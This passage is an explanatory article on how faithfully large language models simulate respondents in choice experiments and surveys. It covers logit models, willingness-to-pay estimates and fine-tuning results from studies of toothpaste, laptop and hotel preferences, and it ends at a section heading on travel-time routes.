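# How faithfully language models simulate respondents in surveys and choice experiments

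## How choice experiments measure preferences and how a model answers one

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options described by a few varying features. Market researchers, who usually call it conjoint analysis, use it to learn what buyers would pay for a feature, sometimes before the feature exists. Transport planners use it to estimate what travellers would pay to save an hour of travel, and political scientists use it to study which policies or candidates voters favour. These surveys can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Since about 2022, researchers have tried a cheaper source of answers called a simulated respondent, which is a large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT) given a description of a person and the survey question. They record the model's output as that person's answer.

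Fidelity, the agreement between simulated and human answers, has no single measure. A simulation can correctly estimate how much people would pay for a feature but still give the wrong number of buyers. This follows from the arithmetic of the choice experiment.

### From choices to dollars

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) reports a typical choice experiment, a laptop survey of about 300 Americans in April 2024. One screen might show a Microsoft Surface Laptop at $1,400 with 8 GB of memory, 256 GB of storage and a 13-inch screen, next to an Apple MacBook Air at $1,000 with the same memory, 1,000 GB of storage and a 15-inch screen. The participant picked one, then said whether they would really buy it or leave the store with nothing. Brand, price, memory, storage and screen size are the attributes. The values an attribute can take are its levels, so price had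 the levels $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400. Each participant answered 12 such tasks, and the survey software kept the attributes nearly uncorrelated across them. In real shops, the better laptop usually costs more, so it is hard to separate the effects of quality and price using sales figures alone. Asking people what a feature is worth to them also works poorly, because few can put a figure on it.

To turn the choices into numbers, analysts usually fit a logit model. It gives each option a utility, a score for how attractive the option is:

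utility = (price coefficient × price) + (feature coefficient × feature) + random term

The coefficients are the weights of the attributes. The random term stands for everything that sways the choice but does not appear in the survey. If that term follows a particular distribution (the "extreme value" distribution), the choice probabilities take a simple form. Write V for the utility without its random term. The probability of choosing A from a set of options is exp(V) for A divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options, and for any two options

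odds of A over B = exp(V of A − V of B)

Equal utilities mean even odds, and a lead of one unit means odds of about 2.7 to 1. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. (The same formula, applied to judgements about which of two AI outputs is better, underlies many reward models, which score outputs during the training of AI systems.)

Willingness to pay comes straight out of the coefficients. Suppose a product gains a feature and its price rises by d dollars. Its utility changes by the feature coefficient plus d times the price coefficient, which is negative. The buyer is no better and no worse off when the two parts cancel, and that happens at

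d = feature coefficient ÷ size of the price coefficient

The "price" need not be one the respondent pays personally. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, a study of how the public values drugs for rare diseases, divided by the coefficient on total cost to the government. Transport researchers divide the coefficient on travel time by the coefficient on travel cost and call the result the value of time.

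If an invented product has a price coefficient of −0.5 per dollar and a feature coefficient of 1.0, the feature is worth 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = $2. When people choose between two versions that are identical except that one has the feature and costs $1 more, that version's utility is higher by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The odds of choosing it are exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1, so 62% of people choose it. Doubling both coefficients, to −1.0 and 2.0, leaves the feature's value at 2.0 ÷ 1.0 = $2 but raises the utility difference to 1.0 and the odds to 2.72 to 1, so 73% choose it.

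| Extra price of the version with the feature | Share choosing it, coefficients −0.5 and 1.0 | Share choosing it, coefficients −1.0 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 88% |
| $1 | 62% | 73% |
| $2 | 50% | 50% |
| $3 | 38% | 27% |

Coefficients double in this way when answers become less noisy. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that a coefficient measures the influence of a listed attribute relative to the influence of everything outside the survey. Someone who answers carelessly, or who cares mostly about things the survey left out, therefore has small coefficients on every attribute. Choice modellers call this common multiplier the scale. Doubling it corresponds to halving the standard deviation of the random term. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data identify only the product of scale and coefficient, and that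 every option becomes equally likely as the noise grows without limit. Willingness to pay is a ratio of coefficients, so the scale cancels out, but choice shares still depend on it. Simulated respondents who answer less noisily than people can therefore yield the right price for a feature but badly exaggerate the effect of a discount. In the table, cutting the premium from $2 to $1 wins over 12% of buyers in one column and 23% in the other.

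Carson and a co-author (2019) showed that the ratio's standard error is, strictly speaking, undefined, because the estimate can't entirely rule out a price coefficient arbitrarily close to zero. If the price coefficient were −0.05 instead of −0.5, the estimated value of the $2 feature would rise to $20. A very high willingness to pay may therefore mean only that price hardly affected the answers.

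### Differences between people

Using one set of coefficients for a population treats everyone in it as having the same tastes. Researchers can easily split the sample, say by income bracket, and estimate coefficients for each group, but this captures only the differences they thought to record. A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary from person to person according to a distribution whose centre and width the researcher estimates. The probability of a choice is then the ordinary logit probability averaged over that distribution. The related latent class model sorts people into a few types, each with its own coefficients. Both models rely on every participant answering several tasks, because a single answer cannot show whether someone strongly prefers a feature or chose it by chance.

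These differences matter commercially. Suppose the average feature coefficient of 1.0 for the invented product comes from two groups of equal size, one with a coefficient of 3.0 and the other with −1.0. At a premium of $4, a population with uniform tastes would choose the feature 27% of the time. The divided population chooses it 39% of the time, almost entirely because 73% of the first group do. A simulation that reproduced the average taste but missed the two groups would underestimate demand, and could lead a company to drop a product that would sell.

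Mixed logit is now routine. A systematic review, *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, covered 28 choice experiments and found that 20 of them examined differences in preference, 15 with mixed logit. Only one reported an analysis of differences in noise. This gap is partly unavoidable, because Hess and Train show that no model of this family can separate differences in noise from other sources of correlated tastes. If every coefficient is larger among richer respondents, they may care more about every attribute, or they may have answered more attentively. Comparing ratios of coefficients between groups is safer than comparing raw coefficients, but with mixed logit even the ratios need care. Dividing one varying coefficient by another can produce a distribution with very long tails, as the guide *utility models* notes, so some analysts estimate the distribution of willingness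 to pay directly.

When a language model replaces the sample, there may be no population to describe. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a plain logit model because its aim was to measure the preferences of one language model in one setting, where a distribution of tastes across individuals would make no sense. A researcher who wants to simulate a population has to supply the individuals.

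### Putting a language model in the respondent's place

The first large attempt to simulate survey respondents with a language model came from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, giving each person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for. The average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1% in the simulated sample, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. For Donald Trump, the simulated and real figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020.

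The simulated vote matched the person's real vote in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement fell to between 53% and 62% among pure independents, little better than chance. The backstory included the person's party, so for a strong partisan the prompt nearly contained the answer. Argyle and colleagues called the result a "silicon sample" and coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in human groups. They set four criteria: text that readers cannot tell from human text, answers from which a reader could guess the backstory, answers that follow naturally from the backstory, and the same patterns of association as in human data. They did not claim to simulate any particular individual.

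Economists took up the idea a few months later. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed *Homo silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. The first draft was by Horton alone and used GPT-3. A researcher gives the simulated agent money, information and tastes, and observes what it does. In one example, since rerun with GPT-4, personas ranging from socialist to libertarian rated how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Each persona rated each of four price rises 100 times. Left-leaning personas objected more, and larger rises drew more objection, as one would expect. But in about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical. The paper recommends using simulation to pilot studies and generate ideas, then confirming the findings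 with real people.

The procedure has changed little since. It starts with a persona prompt, a description of a person placed before the question. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) told GPT-4o that it was a man in his twenties with a high-school education and a wage of $15 an hour, about to drive somewhere on a personal trip, and then listed 13 routes with their tolls and travel times. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) uses a more elaborate prompt that explains what a choice experiment is, presents the tasks one at a time as an online survey would, and states that a valid response always exists, presumably to prevent refusals. Brand and colleagues used a simpler baseline prompt, which described only a shopper whom an interviewer had picked at random.

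A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token. This conversion uses the logit formula, exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Before converting the scores, the model divides them by a setting called temperature. Sun and Zhang (2025) explain in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that at a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most probable token, at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at higher values it draws more evenly.

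When a single token determines the choice, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds between any two options, and therefore every coefficient an analyst would estimate. Willingness to pay does not change, but the choice shares do, as in the table above. The researcher therefore controls part of the noise in a simulated survey by setting the temperature. Most studies leave it at 1, although there is no particular reason to think this matches the noise in human choices. When the model writes out its reasoning before naming an option, randomness enters earlier, and the relationship between temperature and the coefficients is only approximate.

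A single sampled answer reveals little about a model's preferences, so researchers submit the same prompt many times and count the answers. In the study by Brand and colleagues, the laptop attributes make 108 possible laptops and 5,778 pairs. A human participant sees 12 pairs, but the researchers gave the language models all 5,778 and collected 50 answers per pair, for a total of 288,900. Sun and Zhang propose reading the model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling. If Pampers cuts its price and the probability that the model chooses it over Huggies rises from 1% to 49%, the recorded choice at temperature 0 is still Huggies, despite the large effect of the price cut. A further rise to 51% would change the choice to Pampers. Sun and Zhang prove that at temperature 1 the average of the probabilities equals the long-run share of sampled choices. In their pricing experiment, using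 the probabilities took up to 20 times less computation to reach an accurate estimate. The method requires a model whose provider reveals the probabilities.

Neither method can simulate a varied group of people from a single prompt. A hundred answers to the same prompt differ only because of random sampling, whereas a hundred shoppers differ in lasting ways. More repetitions therefore reduce uncertainty about how the language model would answer, but not about how people would. Brand and colleagues did not report standard errors for their simulated willingness to pay, noting that nobody knows how to characterise the sampling uncertainty of a model whose training data and structure are undisclosed.

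The last step is parsing, in which a program converts each reply into a recorded choice. Yan and colleagues simplified this by requiring 13 rankings separated by semicolons. Small decisions about format can change the results. Brand and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, found that the model favoured whichever option came first, so they reversed the order in half of the runs. They also found that the question "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?" produced only a handful of refusals to buy, while "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?" produced many more. Among the replies that named a laptop, market shares were similar under both wordings, so the wording changed the predicted size of the market but had little effect on the comparison between products.

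### Levels of fidelity

Anyone who claims that a simulation "matches" human data should therefore say at which level it matches. Five levels, ordered roughly from least to most demanding, cover most published tests.

| Level | What has to agree | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | The overall share choosing each option, or the mean answer | Forecasting the sales of a fixed range of products |
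| Trade-offs | Ratios of coefficients, such as willingness to pay | Pricing a new feature |
| Group differences | How averages or trade-offs change between, say, income brackets | Deciding which customers to aim at |
| Spread | The full range of answers and tastes, extremes included | Judging whether a niche product has buyers |
| Individual choices | The answer of one particular person | Filling in a question that this person skipped |

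The tests are only roughly in order of difficulty, and passing a harder one does not guarantee passing an easier one. The worked example had the trade-off right but the averages wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) groups the tests into three kinds and describes them as complementary rather than hierarchical, and its data support this. The study gave four language models the profiles of real participants in a 2024 European survey about attitudes to AI. Of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors in predicting individuals, but others sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Conventional statistical models trained on the actual answers predicted individuals best of all, but their predictions bunched far too tightly around the average. The safest guess about a person is the average of similar people, so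 a set of such guesses varies less than the real answers. The paper recommends testing the property that the intended use requires. That seems right, and it means that the single accuracy score buyers of simulated surveys would probably like is not enough.

### Limits of the human benchmark

All of these tests treat human survey answers as the standard, but people do not reliably give the same answer twice. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated one task in a choice experiment, and only 57.9% of participants' choices were the same both times. *Experience and rationality under risk*, an experiment on risky choices, found 70.8% agreement when participants repeated choices between options they valued almost equally, where reversals are most likely. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton,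 Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight prominent studies and concluded that much of the variation in the answers is effectively random.

This noise limits how accurately any simulation can predict individual choices, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Someone who has an 80% chance of picking A each time will repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while always predicting A would be right 80% of the time. A simulation that predicts people's choices better than their own earlier answers do is therefore not necessarily remarkable.

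The other limit is that survey respondents don't spend real money. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in a hypothetical choice, from revealed preferences, which show in what they buy. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. The gap was often negligible in health research but large and nearly universal in consumer and transport research, while environmental studies gave mixed results. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of surveys that ask for a price directly, found that the hypothetical setting distorts willingness to pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. The bias also depends on the type of good. In one pair of experiments, people overstated their willingness to pay when the money went to a wildlife campaign, but showed no significant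 bias when the choice concerned a voucher for themselves.

The bias also differs across the levels of fidelity. Haghani and colleagues report that many studies find it in the total amount people say they would pay and in how often they choose to buy at all, but not in the trade-offs between attributes once the analyst has corrected for scale. Human choice experiments are therefore most trustworthy on trade-offs, and a simulation that copied human survey answers perfectly would also overstate people's willingness to buy. It is unclear whether language models lean towards stated or revealed preferences. Brand and colleagues observe that the models' training text contains both, since people write online about things they have bought and things they are only thinking of buying.

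## Willingness to pay for toothpaste, laptops and tablets

Brand and colleagues first compared their simulated shoppers with a human survey that largely avoids the problem of hypothetical spending. In 2020 Jessica Fong, Tong Guo and Anita Rao ran choice experiments to find out how false claims about ingredients such as fluoride affect what people will pay. *How Debunking Consumers' Misbeliefs Shapes Their Spending* (Mohammed and Vazrapu, 2024) describes these experiments as incentive-compatible, meaning that participants did best by choosing as they would in a shop. The estimates also agreed with actual market outcomes. On average, people would pay $3.27 more for toothpaste with fluoride. False claims about fluoride lowered this amount, and a correction from a regulator raised it.

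### The pilot

In March 2023 Brand and colleagues put similar choices to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Each prompt described a supermarket customer with an annual income of $70,000 who sees one Colgate and one Crest toothpaste, each with or without fluoride and priced at $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99. The six versions of each brand made 36 pairs, and the researchers collected 300 answers for each pair. All 10,800 answers cost $3 and took 35 minutes, according to *Using GPT for Market Research*, a set of slides about the project (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2024).

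A logit model fitted to the answers gave a coefficient of 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 per dollar for price, so the willingness to pay for fluoride was

1.647 ÷ 0.484 = $3.40

The simulated estimate of $3.40 for fluoride is within 4% of the human figure, but it is an extrapolation, because the largest price gap in the simulated survey was $2. At that gap, the answers still favoured fluoride by about 2 to 1 when brand was equal (exp(1.647 − 2 × 0.484) = 1.97).

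The simulation was less accurate for deodorant. People in the benchmark survey would pay $1.97 to avoid aluminium, a common ingredient of antiperspirants, but the simulated figure was $0.91. Brand and colleagues had also tried two simpler methods. In one, they asked the model directly how much more it would pay, and the average answers were $1.20 for fluoride and $1.30 for leaving out aluminium. In the other, they varied the price of one toothpaste against a $4 rival, with and without fluoride, and measured the gap between the two demand curves. At a price of $3, this gave $1.19 for fluoride and $1.26 for leaving out aluminium. They judged both methods inferior to the choice experiment. The benchmark supports that judgement for fluoride, but for aluminium both simpler methods came closer to the benchmark than the choice experiment did. The close match for fluoride, $3.40 against $3.27, is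 therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it occurred for only one of two products and with only one of three methods.

The figure also depended on the model. With the same design, willingness to pay for fluoride was $4.42 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later OpenAI model. It rose to $4.95 when the researchers removed the customer's income from the prompt, and they inferred that the model's "generic" customer earns more than $70,000 a year.

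### Five new surveys

For the main test, Brand and colleagues ran five surveys of the same size in April 2024, including the laptop survey described earlier, and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly identical questions. Two surveys covered toothpaste, two covered laptops and one covered tablets. The second toothpaste survey added two flavours that hardly exist, pancake and cucumber, and the second laptop survey added a built-in projector. These additions matter because companies often want to know about features that nobody has reviewed online yet.

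The model's estimates of willingness to pay for fluoride were now far too high. Its answers implied $8.20 in the first toothpaste survey and $9.30 in the second, though no toothpaste in the survey cost more than $2.99. People valued fluoride at $2.60 and $2.90, not far from the benchmark of $3.27. The model did better on the ordinary alternatives to mint, with penalties for cinnamon and strawberry roughly similar to the participants', although its penalty for strawberry was larger.

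The model's willingness to pay for pancake and cucumber toothpaste had the wrong sign. People disliked both flavours and would have needed a discount of about $7 to choose pancake over mint, whereas the model's answers favoured the new flavours. Brand and colleagues suspect that the model generally leans towards trying new products. Both the people and the model had read a sentence announcing the flavours. When neither toothpaste on offer had one of them, the model more often chose to buy nothing than it had in the first survey. In one reply, the reason given was that the customer wanted to try the new flavours and would therefore buy nothing that day.

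For laptops, the model ranked storage and memory correctly and valued them at 64% to 90% of the human figures. People preferred a MacBook to a Microsoft Surface and a 15-inch screen to a 13-inch one, but the model's answers implied the opposite in both cases. The screen result came partly from the survey's design, which offered only 13 and 15 inches. In a follow-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers favoured 13 inches over both smaller and larger screens. The model did worst on the projector, which it valued at $1,074, about three times the human figure. For tablets, it undervalued the iPad brand by less than $50 but overvalued storage, memory and screen size by 70% to 312%.

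An analyst with only the simulated answers could not have told which of these estimates to trust. The same prompts produced both the accurate and the inaccurate ones, and collecting more answers would not have helped. Brand and colleagues re-estimated the projector's value from a random 1% of the model's 3.5 million answers and got $1,075, almost the same as the estimate from the full set.

### Why a longer prompt changed the value of fluoride

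GPT-3.5 Turbo's willingness to pay for fluoride was $4.95 in the pilot design without income and $8.20 in the main survey. Brand and colleagues attribute the rise to the added flavours and the fuller set of comparisons, which now included two toothpastes of the same brand. They did not test these changes separately, and the wording also changed. The pilot described a "Colgate whitening toothpaste with fluoride" in running text, while the main survey listed fluoride as a separate item marked yes or no.

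*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) offers a general explanation of why such changes affect a model's answers more than people's. When a researcher shows a person a randomly chosen price, the person's income, habits and memory of last week's price stay the same. A simulated shopper has none of these until the prompt or the model supplies them. The model learned from text in which a high price usually goes with other things, such as expensive rival brands, so raising the price in the prompt also changes what the model fills in for everything the prompt leaves out. Its answer then reflects both the price and those other changes.

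To show this, Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to fill in blanks about the shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and even the number of days before the product expired. In a proper experiment, none of these should depend on the stated price. They then asked the model and 991 people whether they would buy the product. The share of people who would buy fell steadily as the price rose, whereas the simulated share first rose and then fell, even after the researchers left out the price of zero.

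Gui and Toubia call such a prompt ambiguous because it can be read as two different questions. It could ask what shoppers do when somebody sets the price at $9, written P(purchase | do(price)) in causal inference, or what they do on occasions when the price happens to be $9, written P(purchase | price). These questions have different answers, so no improvement in the model can make one answer correct for both.

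The researchers also argue that the obvious remedy, specifying more in the prompt, can give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they told the simulated Coca-Cola buyers that a competing drink cost $8.26, the buyers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and have other reasons for their choices. Psychologists call this overweighting focalism. Human participants in choice experiments show it too, but researchers can record people's circumstances without mentioning them in the question and adjust for them in the analysis. With a simulated respondent, the only way to hold something fixed is to put it in the prompt.

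Gui and Toubia also measured how the error changed as they added facts to the description of each person. The error is the average gap between the simulated and human shares of buyers, over every combination of product and price. With 14 demographic facts, it was 22 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut it to 10 points. Adding risk aversion, financial literacy, attitudes to the environment and other traits then raised it, with one small dip, to 20 points at 25 facts. They added the traits in a single fixed order, so it is hard to say whether the longer description or a few particular traits raised the error.

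This argument suggests two possible causes for the jump in fluoride, though Brand and colleagues do not use it to explain the jump, and their data help to choose between them. If the model's answers treated a higher price as a sign of a better product or a richer buyer, price would deter purchases less, so the price coefficient would shrink and every willingness to pay in that survey would grow by the same factor. But in the second laptop survey, the projector came out at three times its human value, while storage and memory, divided by the same price coefficient, came out too low. In the toothpaste surveys, willingness to pay tripled for fluoride but not for cinnamon. Focalism fits this pattern better, since fluoride was a health ingredient with its own yes-or-no line and the projector was a novelty announced in the survey's introduction.

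A small experiment in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* had a similar result. When the prompts explained that access to a hotel's club included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, valued access at HK$1,874 a night. When the researchers removed the explanation and mentioned only access, the value fell to HK$864. Some of that drop is reasonable because breakfast has value, but even the lower figure was about twice the human estimate of HK$437 for the full package.

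Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, which they call unblinding. The prompt states that the survey draws the price at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error in every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the model's assigned role, because the ordinary prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the unblinded one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers.

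### The same laptop survey on other models

Brand and colleagues repeated the first laptop survey on five more models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, undervalued nearly everything. The Claude models overvalued the MacBook by a wide margin and were furthest from the human values for screen size. The two OpenAI models came closest overall, but their values for the MacBook and screen size differed. In the second laptop survey, GPT-4o valued the projector at about $333, very close to the human value, compared with $1,074 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

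The projector result is weak evidence that newer, larger models such as GPT-4o do better. It covers a single feature, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo despite also being newer. A company that chose its model by reputation could have gotten either answer.

### Differences between groups

Brand and colleagues simulated groups by adding a few words to the prompt, such as "You are a customer with an annual income of less than $50,000", and compared the answers with those of participants in the same income bracket. Memory is priced per gigabyte in the table, and the opt-out rate is the share of choices in which the customer bought no laptop.

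| Annual income | Memory, people | Memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo | MacBook over Surface, people | MacBook over Surface, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Opt-out, people | Opt-out, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $17.80 | −$4.40 | $13 | −$3 | 49% | 95% |
| $50,000–74,999 | $26.50 | $2.50 | $32 | $39 | 50% | 34% |
| $75,000–150,000 | $22.10 | $22.90 | $51 | $176 | 52% | 19% |
| Over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 | $226 | $723 | 47% | 34% |

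Income had little effect on how much human participants valued memory and almost none on how often they opted out, but it changed both greatly in the simulation. Simulated customers with low incomes nearly always bought nothing, and the choices of those who did buy implied a negative willingness to pay for memory. Richer simulated customers valued the MacBook more, as richer human participants did, but they also valued memory and storage more, a trend absent from the human data. The stated income seems to have acted as a general instruction to spend more or less.

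Brand and colleagues report in a footnote that the price coefficient for simulated customers earning over $150,000 was positive, meaning that a higher price made a laptop more attractive to them, other things equal. No price rise could offset an improvement for these customers, so the model's dollar figures in the last row, including the $99.60, are meaningless as estimates of willingness to pay.

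The simulation also exaggerated some differences between other groups and understated or reversed others. Democrats valued the MacBook $72 more than Republicans did, but the simulated gap was $625. The gap between women and men was $212 among human participants and $97 in the simulation. Participants with a college education preferred the MacBook and those without one preferred the Surface. In the simulation, both groups disliked the MacBook, and college graduates disliked it more. Black participants opted out of buying less often than white participants (37% versus 54%), but the simulation reversed this difference (65% versus 21%).

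The human figures for small groups are unreliable. The first laptop survey included about 45 Republicans and 39 people earning over $150,000. Republicans valued a MacBook at $42 in that survey and at −$101 in the second, which had new participants. The difference between men and women is more reliable, because both groups were large and the gap appeared in both surveys. The opt-out rates do not depend on a ratio of coefficients, and the difference between 49% and 95% is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

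### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights to make it more likely to produce the replies in a set of examples. Brand and colleagues built each example from the human surveys, combining the usual introduction, the two products a participant had seen, and the participant's choice rewritten as a sentence a customer might say. Each survey yielded about 3,600 examples. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first toothpaste survey and tested it on the second, which had the new flavours. They fine-tuned another on the first laptop survey and tested it on laptops with projectors and on tablets. The test surveys had new participants, so the model could not succeed by memorising individuals.

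Training worked fairly well within a product category. The value of fluoride dropped to about the human level, the preference for MacBooks changed from negative to positive, and the share of customers who bought nothing moved closer to the human share. The results for new features are more interesting because the training examples did not include those features. Cucumber and pancake flavors both changed from liked to disliked. The value of cucumber came within 30% of the human value, but pancake reached only −$2.40, compared with −$7 for humans. The value of a projector fell from three times the human value to almost exactly the human value. The estimate for screen size did not improve.

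After training on laptops, the model's values for brand, storage and memory on tablets moved further from the human ones. Its value for screen size came closer in dollars but ended up with the wrong sign. Brand and colleagues suggest that the cause was the difference in attribute levels between the two products. The laptops had 8 to 32 GB of memory and the tablets 4 or 8, so the training examples included no differences below 8 GB. The researchers add that the untrained model had been least accurate on tablets.

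Gui and Toubia had more success across categories. They divided their 40 products into four groups, such as drinks and household supplies, trained GPT-4o mini on three groups and tested it on the fourth. The error fell from 53 percentage points to 13, and to 11 when both the training examples and the test prompts explained that the price was random. Transfer was easier in their study because the only question was whether people would buy a familiar product at a given price, and because the training examples covered about 30 products instead of one. The model probably learned how buyers react to prices in general, which would help little in estimating how much they value a gigabyte in a tablet.

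Brand and colleagues then tried to correct the group differences. They trained another model on the first laptop survey, with each participant's gender and income bracket included in the prompt, and tested it on the second survey.

| Group | MacBook over Surface: people | Before training | After training | Projector: people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −$50 | −$74 | $45 | $288 | $756 | $176 |
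| Women | $249 | −$73 | $57 | $351 | $977 | $171 |
| Republicans | −$101 | −$134 | $68 | $255 | −$58 | $196 |
| Democrats | $309 | −$30 | $52 | $308 | $818 | $177 |
| Income under $50,000 | −$53 | −$28 | $47 | $219 | −$118 | $169 |
| Income $75,000–150,000 | $212 | −$70 | $52 | $430 | $637 | $174 |

Training removed the large swings between simulated groups, but it also removed nearly all the differences found among real respondents. Real men and women differed by $299 in their willingness to pay for the MacBook, while the trained model put the gap at $12. The model's opt-out rates for the four income brackets, which ranged from 24% to 85% before training, were all 48% or 49% afterward. The failure on politics is understandable because the training prompts did not mention party, but every prompt included gender and income.

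A likely reason is that training rewards the model for predicting single choices, which depend far more on the two laptops being compared than on who is choosing. The model can get most of the available improvement by learning how the average participant chooses. The richest bracket also contributed fewer than 500 of the roughly 3,550 examples, and many of those answers were noisy. Brand and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each customer segment, which would first require a sizeable human survey of every segment.

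The last three columns also weaken the best fine-tuning result. The first fine-tuned model matched the human value of the projector almost exactly. This one was trained on nearly the same answers, with gender and income added to the prompt, but it valued the projector at $169 to $196 for every group, well below what most groups of people would pay. Its estimates still had the correct sign and roughly the right size.

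### The authors' conclusion and newer models

The researchers have grown more cautious over time. In May 2024, Israeli and colleagues told audiences that GPT's estimates were realistic and consistent with existing research. In the October 2025 version of the paper, they still call the estimates realistic and recommend using simulation to narrow down ideas before testing them with people. In the abstract of the April 2026 revision, Brand and colleagues describe the untrained estimates as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and conclude that language models should supplement human studies, not replace them. They expect the most reliable gains where a company already has survey data from the same category and population.

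Readers draw different conclusions from the study depending on which version they know. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, from February 2026, cites it as showing that simulated willingness to pay is in line with human preferences. Four months later, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite it as showing that the estimates are inaccurate and that the method fails on demographic groups. A related line of work combines simulated and human answers statistically. *Large Language Models for Market Research* reports that simply adding simulated answers to human ones does not reduce the amount of human data needed.

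GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and the nearest tests on newer models use other products. The hotel study included Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, and compared it with a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The model was choosing on a user's behalf, so this is not a strict repeat. Its values for a minibar with alcohol and a smartphone in the room were within about 30% of the human ones, better than GPT-4o's for either overall. Its value for club access was still twice the human figure, its value for free cancellation more than three times, and its value for a harbour view about a third.

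Descriptions of the user had an even more extreme effect than in the laptop survey. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time. For a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, its choices implied a value of HK$92,562 a night for club access, compared with HK$513 among real business guests. Some of this is to be expected, since a person who isn't paying has little reason to look at the price. But real business guests valued club access only about HK$100 more than leisure guests did, even though employers were presumably paying for some of them too.

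Market research companies have run their own tests. Ipsos' *The Viability of Large Language Models for Conjoint and MaxDiff Analysis* describes a comparison of more than 250,000 simulated answers with real data, but the company provides the full results only on request.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010 so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Participants considered three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift, and said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The study does not estimate willingness to pay. GPT-5.2's predicted brand shares were off by 13 percentage points on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 16, and those of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, by 5.5. Ignoring the promotions and always predicting the overall human shares would have given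 an error of 18 points, so all three models captured some of the effect of promotions on brand choice.

Whether people would buy at all was harder to simulate, as it had been with laptops. Four of the ten models chose to buy noodles under every promotion. This reduced their accuracy only slightly, because about 95% of the human answers were also purchases. The human purchase rate also varied so little between promotions that the survey is a weak test of how well models simulate this decision. The results were clearer for the number of packs, where all ten models were further from the human distribution than a forecast that repeated the overall human pattern for every promotion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far away as that forecast.

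## Trading money against time and comfort

The value of travel time is the amount a traveller would pay to arrive an hour sooner. Governments use it when they decide which roads to build, because time savings can make up as much as 80% of a road scheme's estimated benefits, according to *The income elasticity of the value of travel time savings* (Binsuwadan, Wardman and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have estimated it from people's choices since the 1960s, so simulated drivers can be compared with far more human evidence than simulated toothpaste buyers can.

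### Ranking 13 routes

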